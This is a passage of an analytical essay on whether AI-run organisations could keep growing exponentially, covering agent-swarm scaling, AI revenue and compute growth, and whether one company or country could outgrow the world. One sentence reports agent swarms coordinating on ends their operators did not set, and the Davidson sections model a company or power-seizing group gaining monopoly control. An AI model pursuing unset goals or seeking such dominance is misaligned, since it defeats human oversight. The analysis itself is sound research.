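Developers have since begun to train models to work together. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and that messages from other agents disrupted them, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*. OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. The management scholar who writes One Useful Thing had expected people to have to design teams of agents as carefully as they design companies, but in *The Dot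 and the Swarm* he says he now thinks he was wrong, because AI can learn to organise work too. The losses that Kim and colleagues measured in 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what current models would lose.

The gains from adding agents are still modest. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Claude Mythos rival GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 88.8% of tasks in a test of command-line work when it ran alone, and 91.9% in a mode that hands parts of a task to several agents at once. The multi-agent mode had about a quarter fewer failures, though some of the improvement may come from extra computing power.

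Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 in larger groups, and Understanding AI reports that most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten. When the groups had two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents mainly saved time.

In *Swarm scaling* (2026), Ord estimates that the speed of a group of GPT-5.6 Sol agents grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. If the exponent is 0.6, ten agents do in an hour what one agent would do in four, but they do two and a half times as much work in total. A hundred agents would be about 16 times as fast as one. Imas and colleagues give a range of 0.48 to 0.68 and report that running more agents brought roughly half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer. They also warn that the exponent understates the economic value of large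 groups, because customers will often pay to get something sooner.

Some results are more favourable to teams. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley found in September 2026 that teams beat single agents on certain tests even when the single agent had plenty of time and computing power. The single agent failed one task altogether. Understanding AI notes that teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way. AI research often involves such tasks, so it may suit teams better than Ord's range suggests.

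In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam takes the more pessimistic results as evidence against a software intelligence explosion. He points out that Chan and colleagues assume research becomes 2.6 times as fast when the number of researchers doubles. But he argues that in the tests of large groups, problem-solving ability rises at best logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in agents adds at most a fixed amount, too little to keep the feedback loop accelerating.

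If AI teams have an exponent of 0.6 and human teams have about the same, progress would still speed up, but more gradually. Estimates of r, the returns to research, already reflect how much human researchers get in each other's way, so r wouldn't change. With the r of 1.39 that Chan and colleagues use, each doubling of software efficiency would take 11% less time than the one before, instead of 24% less. The case for acceleration would be weaker if AI teams were harder to scale than human ones. Test scores can't show whether they are, partly because scores flatten as they approach 100%, whatever the size of the group.

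### Software projects and a mathematical proof

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, had groups of agents write a version of the database program SQLite. The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no access to the original code, the tests or the internet. Some agents planned and divided up the work, and others carried it out.

Lin compared an old and a new system for coordinating the agents, using the same models and time limit. After four hours, databases built under the new system passed 73–85% of the hidden tests, compared with 11–77% under the old one. With more time, every group under the new system passed all the tests.

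The difference was largest when every agent was a copy of Grok 4.5. Under the old system, the copies made 68,000 changes to the code in about two hours, which conflicted with one another more than 70,000 times before Cursor stopped the run. A total of 1,173 agents worked on the most contested file. Planners who didn't know about each other's work built three separate packages for the same database language. The new system produced fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

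These copies had identical weights, a common goal and no career interests, yet they still overwrote each other's work. This supports Shah's worry that a plan can be hard to coordinate even when everyone wants it to succeed. As a human manager might, Cursor now has planners record their decisions in shared documents, a neutral agent settle conflicting changes, and reviewers running on different models check the work.

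The experiment also supports Trammell's view that better tools raise the number of agents that can usefully work at once. Under the new system, the Grok agents made changes at about one-seventieth of the old rate, so avoiding pointless work accounted for much of the improvement. But Lin is describing his own company's product, and Cursor didn't test how results varied with the number of agents. It ran single agents only to compare costs, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a group was better than one agent with more time.

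In Cursor's cheapest run, which cost $1,339, a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the planning and a cheaper model did most of the work. A run that used GPT-5.5 for everything cost $10,565. An AI-run organisation would therefore have a good reason to use different models, even though the argument that AIs can coordinate easily is strongest when they are all copies of one model.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Naam, the group had about 10,000 agents and ran for 88 hours. Brown gave most of the credit to the unreleased model the agents ran on, and said he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". He thought 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't checked because running thousands of agents is expensive.

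Imas and colleagues apply Brown's figure to recent breakthroughs in general, but Brown gave it as an informal judgement about this one proof. The figure is also compatible with the group having been very useful. If Ord's range held for a group this large, 10,000 agents would work 100 to 630 times as fast as one. A single agent would then have needed between one and six years to do what the group did in less than four days, assuming it could keep track of the problem for that long.

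Large groups of agents have also coordinated on ends that their operators did not set, as CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* describes.

### AI teams and human teams

Ord considers his range very consistent with economists' estimates for human teams. Other comparisons are rougher. In the shouting experiment by Latané and colleagues, six people made about 2.2 times as much noise as one, which gives an exponent of 0.43. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that their formula for the declining value of added agents also fits classic studies of human groups. Exponents for open-source projects were both above and below 1.

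None of these studies gave people and AI agents the same task, so they can't show which coordinate better. But they do make it hard to argue that AI agents already avoid the losses that human teams suffer. The best group sizes also look similar to those of human teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents developing web applications used the fewest tokens each in groups of about eight. However, low token use doesn't show that a group works well, because an agent may use few tokens when it has little to do.

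AI groups can clearly form faster than human ones. OpenAI could start 10,000 equally skilled agents at once and stop them four days later, while a human organisation would need years to recruit and train that many mathematicians. The experiments therefore give much stronger support to the claim that copying agents removes the delays of hiring and training than to the claim that it removes the other problems that come with size.

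### From one task to a whole organisation

An exponent from a single task is a poor estimate of γ, the scale exponent of a whole organisation. If gains start at twice upkeep in the growth model used earlier, a γ of 0.48 to 0.68 would stop growth after two or three doublings. Human companies with similar losses inside their teams have grown far beyond that.

They can do so because an organisation doesn't have to put everyone on the same task. Suppose a company has 100 teams of ten agents, each serving a different customer. At an exponent of 0.6, doubling the size of every team would raise output by about 52%. Adding another 100 teams for another 100 customers could nearly double output. Only the work that connects the teams, such as setting priorities and keeping shared code consistent, would keep γ below 1. If agents spent 5% of their time on this work and doubling the company's size raised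 that to 6%, output would rise by 98%, a γ of about 0.985.

Experiments on single tasks can also make coordination look too easy. Cursor's agents had a detailed manual to follow, and a command-line task has a clear goal. A company's goals are often vague, and it may take years to find out whether a decision was right. The runs lasted only hours or days, which left little time for the agents' aims to drift apart. The range of sizes was also narrow, since going from one agent to 100 is fewer than seven doublings, and the disagreement about AI-run organisations is about what would happen over twenty or more.

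### A more decisive experiment

Trammell suggests using NanoGPT, a small language model, as the test problem for his proposed experiment. Groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents could start from the same version of the program and spend, say, 48 hours making it train more efficiently. Researchers could compare how long each group took to reach the same level of efficiency, since at that point every group would have used up about the same share of the easy improvements.

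Two further comparisons would make the results easier to interpret. In one, the same number of agents would work without communicating, and the researchers would keep the best result. If the agents that communicated did no better, the group's size would have helped only by giving it more attempts. In the other, a single agent would get as much total computing power as the whole group and as much time as it needed to use it. Every agent would also need enough chips to test its ideas, or the experiment might measure a shortage of chips instead of a failure to coordinate.

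Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models and coordination tools would show how fast the useful group size is rising, and so which of Trammell's three cases applies. Imas and colleagues similarly recommend tracking how output changes with the number of identical copies when each copy has a fixed amount of computing power. Giving human teams the same problem would provide the direct comparison that is still missing.

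Estimating γ for an organisation would require a different experiment, in which there is more work than any group could finish. For several months, groups of 100 and 10,000 agents could each maintain as many software projects as they could handle, deciding for themselves how to divide the work. Researchers would count only the changes that users accepted and kept. If the larger group produced 10% less per agent, γ would be about 0.98, and the growth model would allow more than 40 doublings. If it produced 40% less per agent, γ would be about 0.89, and growth in the model would stop after nine doublings.

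## What AI growth to date shows and what has paid for it

By several measures, AI has grown faster than any large company on record. But people still run the companies behind this growth, and investors and suppliers have paid for much of it. The growth is therefore only indirect evidence of how long AI systems could grow exponentially by reinvesting their own output.

### The main series

The table counts doublings, or halvings in the case of cost. The dates differ because some measurements began later than others.

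| Series | Period | Recent doubling time | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a leading model | 2010 to 2024 | 5–6 months | about 30 |
| World AI computing capacity | early 2022 to mid-2026 | about 9 months | about 10 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 2023 to autumn 2026 | 6 months | 6.5 |
| Cost of a given score on a science test | January 2025 to mid-2026 | about 3 months, averaged over many tests | 9.5 |
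| Time horizon | 2022 to November 2026 | 3.6 months | about 12 |
| Anthropic's revenue | early 2023 to October 2026 | 6–7 months | about 12 |

The training figure is an Epoch AI estimate from 2024, when compute for leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. Growth has recently been slower, at 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. On a measure that also counts memory and the connections between chips, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

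Cost has fallen fastest. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster than that average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. The rate depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a typical fall of five- to tenfold a year, and cites falls of 24.5-fold on one set of maths problems and 3.2-fold on another.

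Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in METR's first paper on the subject that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces them from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours in February 2026. The latest figure is 27 hours, 12 doublings from 30 seconds. That count is approximate because the latest figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks.

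METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside two AI companies to estimate the longest tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. His estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, which he calculates are 33 and 41 times shorter than METR's trend implies. If the gap were constant, it would matter little for how long growth lasts, since a factor of 41 is just over five doublings, or 19 months at the current pace. More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly than the trend between June and October 2026. This claim rests on only four months of data from one company, which he had to adjust for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

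These six series are linked, because spending buys compute, compute helps to raise ability, and customers pay for ability. Their steep growth is therefore much weaker evidence than the same growth in six unrelated series would be.

### Revenue compared with past companies

AI companies usually report run-rate revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year. Anthropic's was $14 billion in February 2026, after growing tenfold a year for three years, according to Alberto's *Weekly Top Picks #114* (2026). It was about $81 billion on 31 October, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

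Extrapolating backwards at tenfold growth a year puts Anthropic's revenue run rate at about $140 million in February 2024, close to Amazon's sales in 1997. Anthropic's run rate has since doubled about nine times in under three years. Amazon, which has one of the best long-term growth records of any company, took about 17 years to double its sales that many times.

None of the already large companies in Mauboussin and Callahan's records grew 15-fold in five years, while Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold in the first ten months of 2026. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026, so Anthropic was not simply taking sales from its rivals.

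Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, doubling roughly every two months, but its doubling time has since lengthened to six or seven months. In its filing, the company warns that growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI's revenue has grown more slowly throughout, by about 3.4 times a year since it passed $1 billion, according to Epoch AI.

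### Who has paid for the growth

An AI system compounds on its own output if that output pays for or produces what the next round of growth needs. So far, AI companies have relied heavily on money from people who expect to be repaid later to fund their growth.

In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure but had revenue of $4.6 billion, according to a draft prospectus described by Inc. Russia, citing Reuters. It therefore needed outside money even before paying salaries. In February 2026 it raised $30 billion from investors.

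Lenders then paid for much of the hardware. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing computing systems and data centres for Anthropic. Separate companies borrow the money, buy the chips or put up the buildings, and repay the loans from rent. Broadcom and Google, which profit when more of Google's chips come into use, promise to cover part of the losses if the rent stops. On the chip loans, lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom guarantees but wanted 8.5% on the debt it doesn't, partly because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. Still, the credit of these two older companies is part of the reason so much could be borrowed for Anthropic at such low rates.

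Anthropic's finances improved in 2026. In the third quarter, it earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on compute, with revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*.

These figures give a rough estimate of how fast Anthropic could grow on its own surplus. An 11% margin on $16.8 billion is about $1.8 billion, or 19% of the quarter's spending on compute. If Anthropic spent all of that on renting more compute the next quarter, and each extra dollar earned as much as before, its compute spending would double in about a year, compared with every six months at its recent pace. The estimate is generous, because adjusted profits usually leave out some costs and somebody else would still have to pay for the chips and buildings up front. Even so, Anthropic could not cover its computing bill in 2025,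 and it could now probably keep growing quickly with much less outside funding, as long as it kept finding customers.

Outside funding makes growth faster, but it can also make it end more abruptly. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That equals about eleven years of revenue at the October rate, and half of it falls due by the end of 2030. A company that reinvests only its own surplus can slow down gradually if demand weakens, but one with commitments this large has to keep growing to meet them.

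The largest cloud companies are stretching their finances too. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that they were expected to make nearly $700 billion in capital investments that year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that their capital spending would exceed the cash their businesses bring in by the third quarter of 2026.

In May 2026 Anthropic had revenue of roughly $14 million per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million, more than any other large listed technology company. Epoch AI considers such rapid growth in revenue per employee unusual for companies of their size and thinks that AI may have made the staff more productive. But these companies mostly sell the use of computers, and a business that spends more than half its revenue on compute can have high revenue per employee even if its staff are no more productive than anyone else's. High revenue per employee is therefore not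 enough to show that AI is already replacing the organisation around it.

### How much of AI research AI now does

AI can also compound by improving itself, which doesn't show up directly in the accounts. Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems, according to the company's August 2026 risk report (described in Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic says its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

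The speedup in the research itself is harder to establish. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that eight times as much code, if it is as good as before, implies that researchers are more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree. In a survey by METR (2026), people who use AI at work estimated that it had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had in mind METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

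The best evidence comes from a METR team that studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. In November 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index of test scores, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. On those figures, using AI raised the earlier pace by roughly 70%.

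In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated a far larger effect on their own work, saying AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers very little weight. If they were even half right, most of the individual gain would be lost before it sped up the company's overall progress, as would happen if experiments or decisions had become the slowest step.

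METR's estimate could be too high. The index covers well-specified tasks that a computer can mark, and Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are also easy to check. AP notes that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the estimate.

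Naam cites a competing analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. This is partly compatible with METR's finding, because METR ruled out only one input, faster growth in training compute, and companies have also been spending more on experiments, data and people.

METR's result is probably the first good measurement of AI output feeding back into AI growth. But people still direct the research, mostly using AI as an assistant, and the amount of hardware is still rising. A lasting twofold speed-up would only make the exponential steeper. For the growth rate to keep rising, each generation of models would have to speed up research by more than the last. Anthropic had earlier estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The increase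 is consistent with a growing speed-up, but it is well within the margin of error.

### Ord's argument that the gains are too expensive to last

Toby Ord argues that steady progress has needed exponentially growing inputs, which nobody can supply for long. His evidence, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, is a comparison of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was trained to reason step by step, with the earlier model he assumes it was built from.

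The reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher on a set of hard maths problems. Only six of those points came from doing better with the same amount of text, and the other 28 came from letting it write up to 30 times as much before answering. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on a science test and 92% on a maths competition. Each further gain of the same size required multiplying the length of the reasoning again. A company pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training once.

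His analysis of AI agents raises a similar worry. Agents can complete longer and longer tasks, but the cost may be rising faster than the length. For example, suppose the cost triples each time task length doubles. The agent's cost for each hour's worth of human work then rises by 50% with each doubling. An agent that started at 1% of a person's wage would cost more than the person by the twelfth doubling.

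In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord describes his evidence that this is happening as weak and the trend as noisy, since METR published little data on costs. A reader there objected that a task twice as long may be worth more than twice as much, in which case customers might be willing to pay the higher price.

The main reply to Ord is that any given ability soon gets cheaper. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI accepts Ord's reasoning but thinks Ord underestimates how quickly costs fall, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). If costs fall tenfold each year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Ord and Denain can both be right, because the hardest task a model can do may get more expensive each year while last year's hardest task gets cheaper. At Epoch AI's newer rate of 13-fold a year, a task that costs 100 times too much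 becomes affordable in under two years. High costs would then delay wide use of each new ability but not prevent it.

But Ord's argument still applies to spending. If Anthropic's compute bill, now about $40 billion a year, kept growing fourfold annually, it would exceed $10 trillion in four years. Algorithms and chips would keep improving after spending levelled off. *The Price of Progress* attributes about a threefold annual fall in cost to better algorithms, and Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar rose by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025. At those rates, the effective compute that a fixed budget could buy would grow about 4.5-fold a year. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so with flat spending it would double about two-thirds as often as it does now.

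That estimate may be too optimistic, because it assumes that algorithms would keep improving as fast without increasingly large computers to test them on. But AI could speed up the search for better algorithms, as METR thinks it already has. Ord gives a good reason to expect growth to slow once budgets stop rising, but not to end then.

### Forecasts that were too low

People who expected AI growth to slow soon have a poor recent record. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

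Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted a score of 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, but models reached 94% by September.

This is a reason to distrust cautious forecasts of the next year or two and to take the companies' own forecasts more seriously. It is less useful for judging how long growth will last. All the forecasts concerned the same boom, so one surprise, such as how quickly coding agents improved, could account for many of the errors. The revenue error is also small when measured in doublings. Anthropic's October run rate and OpenAI's, which was near $50 billion, add up to about $130 billion, half a doubling more than the superforecasters expected.

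### Why a long trend says little about its end

A logistic curve far below its ceiling looks almost the same as an exponential, and no measure of AI progress is precise enough to tell them apart. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes the same point about its own data, in which small differences would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

Apparent slowdowns can also mislead. Epoch AI noticed that Anthropic's revenue growth had fallen after July 2025 from tenfold a year to sevenfold, and suggested that the company might already be slowing down. Anthropic's revenue then grew fivefold in five months. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that time horizons would grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a large share of compute. At the end of 2026 they were still growing tenfold a year, as they were when the prediction was made.

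The length of a trend so far is weak evidence of how long it will continue. If nothing indicates how far along a trend is, we can treat every point in its life as equally likely, which gives an even chance that it is between a quarter and three-quarters complete. A series that has doubled 12 times would then have an even chance of between four and 36 more doublings, a one-in-four chance of fewer and a one-in-four chance of more. At the current pace of time horizons, that range runs from just over a year to almost 11 years. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, held for more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, so anyone who had expected it to end after a dozen doublings would have been badly wrong.

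AI companies could grow quickly at first by using what other industries had built. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to making chips for AI. Vast amounts of text were already in digital form, and most office work already happened on computers. Second Thoughts compares these conditions to a boulder perched at the edge of a cliff. AI companies can use up that stock only once, so the first ten doublings of computing capacity are a poor guide to the cost of the next ten.

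A known ceiling is better evidence of how long growth can last than any fitted curve. Ten more doublings would take Anthropic's revenue to about $83 trillion a year, most of what the world economy now produces. The company's revenue can't double as many times again as it already has unless the economy grows much larger. The time horizon has no similar known ceiling, so it could keep doubling after revenue stops doubling.

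## Whether one AI-run organisation could outgrow its competitors

An organisation can stop growing while AI as a whole keeps growing, because rivals can copy its methods and win its customers. Economies of scale like those Dai describes would favour a large AI-run company, but it could keep outgrowing its competitors only if it benefited more from its improvements than they did.

### Whether improvements stay in one place

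*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints an argument, begun in 2008, about whether one AI could outgrow its competitors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought an AI able to improve itself could leave everything else far behind within weeks or hours. Robin Hanson, an economist, expected improvements to spread, so that the whole economy would speed up together.

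Hanson's test case is an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson thinks Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this. In the 1960s Engelbart's team built the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext as part of a plan to use better tools to make better tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically more productive. Hanson thinks it fell short because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

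Yudkowsky replied that a lead also depends on how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself again. He thought an AI would do this much faster than Engelbart's programmers could. He also expected gains to stay within the project that made them, because the AI projects of the time had so little in common that one could hardly use another's code or knowledge. Hanson expected designs to converge as the technology matured, which would make sharing easier.

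*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, concludes that Hanson was clearly right on this point. Most leading systems came to use the same basic design, the transformer, so an improvement to it helps nearly everyone. The review also finds that progress needed far more computing power than Yudkowsky expected, though he was right about other things, including that attempts to write an AI's knowledge by hand would fail.

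That record mostly covers AI that people were improving, but the dispute is about AI that improves itself. Companies have also become more secretive. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that AI developers rarely publish even how well their models predict text.

In a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. If AI speeds up research almost as much outside the project as inside it, the project gains little advantage. Isolation would keep rivals from copying its work, but would also deprive it of the revenue it needs to grow. Anthropic, for example, could hardly pay for its computers without customers.

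In the same post, Hanson suggested that software might take centuries to rival human abilities, which now looks badly wrong. His argument was also about a small project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, whereas Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing, which few others can match. By Hanson's list of factors, unequal resources and past wins that help a company win again widen a lead, while leaks, shared standards and dependence on other firms' products narrow it.

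### When a lead widens

If two companies grow at the same constant percentage rate, one that starts twice as large stays twice as large. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought considers what happens if growth is faster than exponential. Once AI can do all cognitive and physical work, countries could turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. In his simplest model, without trade or copying, a country's output after t years is

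Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t),

where Y0 is its initial output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so larger countries grow faster. Suppose k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 4 and 2, growing at 4% and 2% a year.

| Years | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's output as a multiple of follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 12.5 | 8 | 2.7 | 3 |
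| 20 | 20 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 24 | 100 | 3.8 | 26 |
| 24.75 | 400 | 4.0 | 101 |

The leader's output would become infinite in year 25, when the follower's would have doubled only once. Real growth would reach some limit before then. Most of the gap also opens very late, so a leader whose growth stopped accelerating after 20 years would be only six times as large as the follower.

The equation describes an extreme case, equivalent to a scale exponent (γ) of 2 in the growth model used earlier. If we ignore upkeep, a company that starts twice as large as its rival and doubles ten times ends up about a thousand times as large as the rival with an exponent of 2. It ends up 3.8 times as large with an exponent of 1.1, still twice as large with 1, and only 1.4 times as large with 0.9.

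An organisation with an exponent slightly below 1 could still double in size many times, but smaller rivals could catch up. So whether the exponent reaches 1 matters much more for outgrowing competitors than for growing at all. Large human companies usually grow more slowly than small ones, and an AI-run company would have to reverse that pattern to outgrow smaller rivals.

### Trade, supplies and copying

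Countries that trade with each other tend to grow together, so in Davidson's model a larger trading bloc can outgrow a smaller one. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could form a larger bloc and outgrow it. But Davidson argues that AI could first raise the leading country's share above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the US to about 70%. The US and its allies together already produce more than half.

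A company is in a weaker position, because it buys nearly everything it uses from others. Even a large country would struggle to supply itself. To make advanced chips without foreign suppliers, the US would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Davidson answers that if an end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half. It could also threaten to stop trading to get better terms, or reduce its dependence gradually.

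The strength of this answer depends on how fast growth has become. Losing two-thirds of output sets growth back by about 1.6 doublings, which would take 19 months to recover at one doubling a year but only seven weeks at one a month. The answer also assumes that everyone loses equally, which is doubtful if the other side has the most important suppliers.

Davidson finds it a more convincing objection that rivals could copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had developed. OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, made similar models much easier to build. Rivals can train on the output of any AI that a company sells access to, and can take apart any robot they can buy.

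Selling abroad would also be very profitable. AI supplies thinking, which is worth most when combined with workers and factories, and most of those are outside the US. Competing American companies would sell German manufacturers advice on building better robots, and those robots would be in Germany. Davidson concludes that a country could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to block such sales. A group that had seized power might make that effort, and so might an alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian states.

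One company could refuse these sales more easily than a country full of competing companies could. But it would give up revenue, so Hanson's objection to isolation applies here too.

Any lead would also fade once the leader reached the limits of technology, because others could then catch up. Davidson suggests that a leader could make its advantage permanent by being first to claim resources in space, where almost all of the sun's energy goes. Less than a billionth of it reaches the Earth. He is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources.

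### One company against the rest of the world

Davidson thinks it unlikely that a single company could outgrow everyone else, but more plausible than it sounds. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else, going through a burst of software progress and using the resulting lead to buy most of the world's AI chips.

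The company would then need to acquire more than half of the world's productive physical capital before a rival caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of this capital, too much to buy even at $1 trillion a year, so the company would need factories and robots that build more factories and robots. Davidson makes what he calls a generous assumption, that the company starts with $1 trillion of this capital and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. Its capital would then have to double every month to complete the nine doublings described earlier. The table shows what happens at slower rates if nobody else's capital grows.

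| Time for capital to double | Company's capital after nine months | Share of the world's capital | Time needed to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 0.4% | 8.6 years |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | 0.7% | 4.3 years |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2% | 2.2 years |
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 56% | 8.6 months |

The $1 trillion starting point may be harder to reach than the table suggests. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 was the largest in history and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). That is about a twelfth of the starting point. Anthropic has committed to spend far more than this on computing, but computers in a data centre don't build more computers.

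Davidson originally estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AI reached human level, which would be far too slow for the company to outgrow its competitors. He later decided that the estimate should assume the AI a company would have after the software feedback loop had run, which would be much better at designing robots and factories. He now considers fast enough doubling more plausible, and thinks doubling might take only weeks with the best possible technology.

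Hanson gets a similar figure from economic history. In his preferred model, the world economy's doubling time fell about 250-fold when farming replaced hunting, and about 140-fold when industry replaced farming. Another fall of that size would cut a doubling time of 15 years to between three and six weeks. Two past changes are a weak basis for predicting a third, and they don't indicate when it would come or whether one company could keep the gains.

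The world's AI computing capacity already doubles about every nine months, but the rest of the economy supplies the factories, power stations and workers for that growth. A self-reproducing industry would have to supply these itself, so even a doubling time of one year would be remarkably fast. Existing firms could shorten that time by sharing their machines and expertise, but a firm like ASML might demand a large part of the profits, or wait a few months and deal with the next AI company instead.

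### How far behind the followers are

The best current evidence on copying comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long these models took to match the earlier scores of the best closed models. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October, a figure that Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* also reports. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from time horizons in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the full gap is probably larger than any of these figures.

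The lag seems to have shrunk. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months in July 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. But the shorter lag may overstate how much ground the followers have gained because, as the AI blogger thezvi writes in *On Kimi K3*, "the months are denser now". If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as it did before October 2025, as METR found, then Raschka's three months contain as much progress as six months did then.

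A lag matters more the faster the leader is growing. If a follower reaches the leader's present position after a fixed lag, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(lag / leader's doubling time).

| Leader's doubling time | Advantage with a three-month lag | Advantage with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
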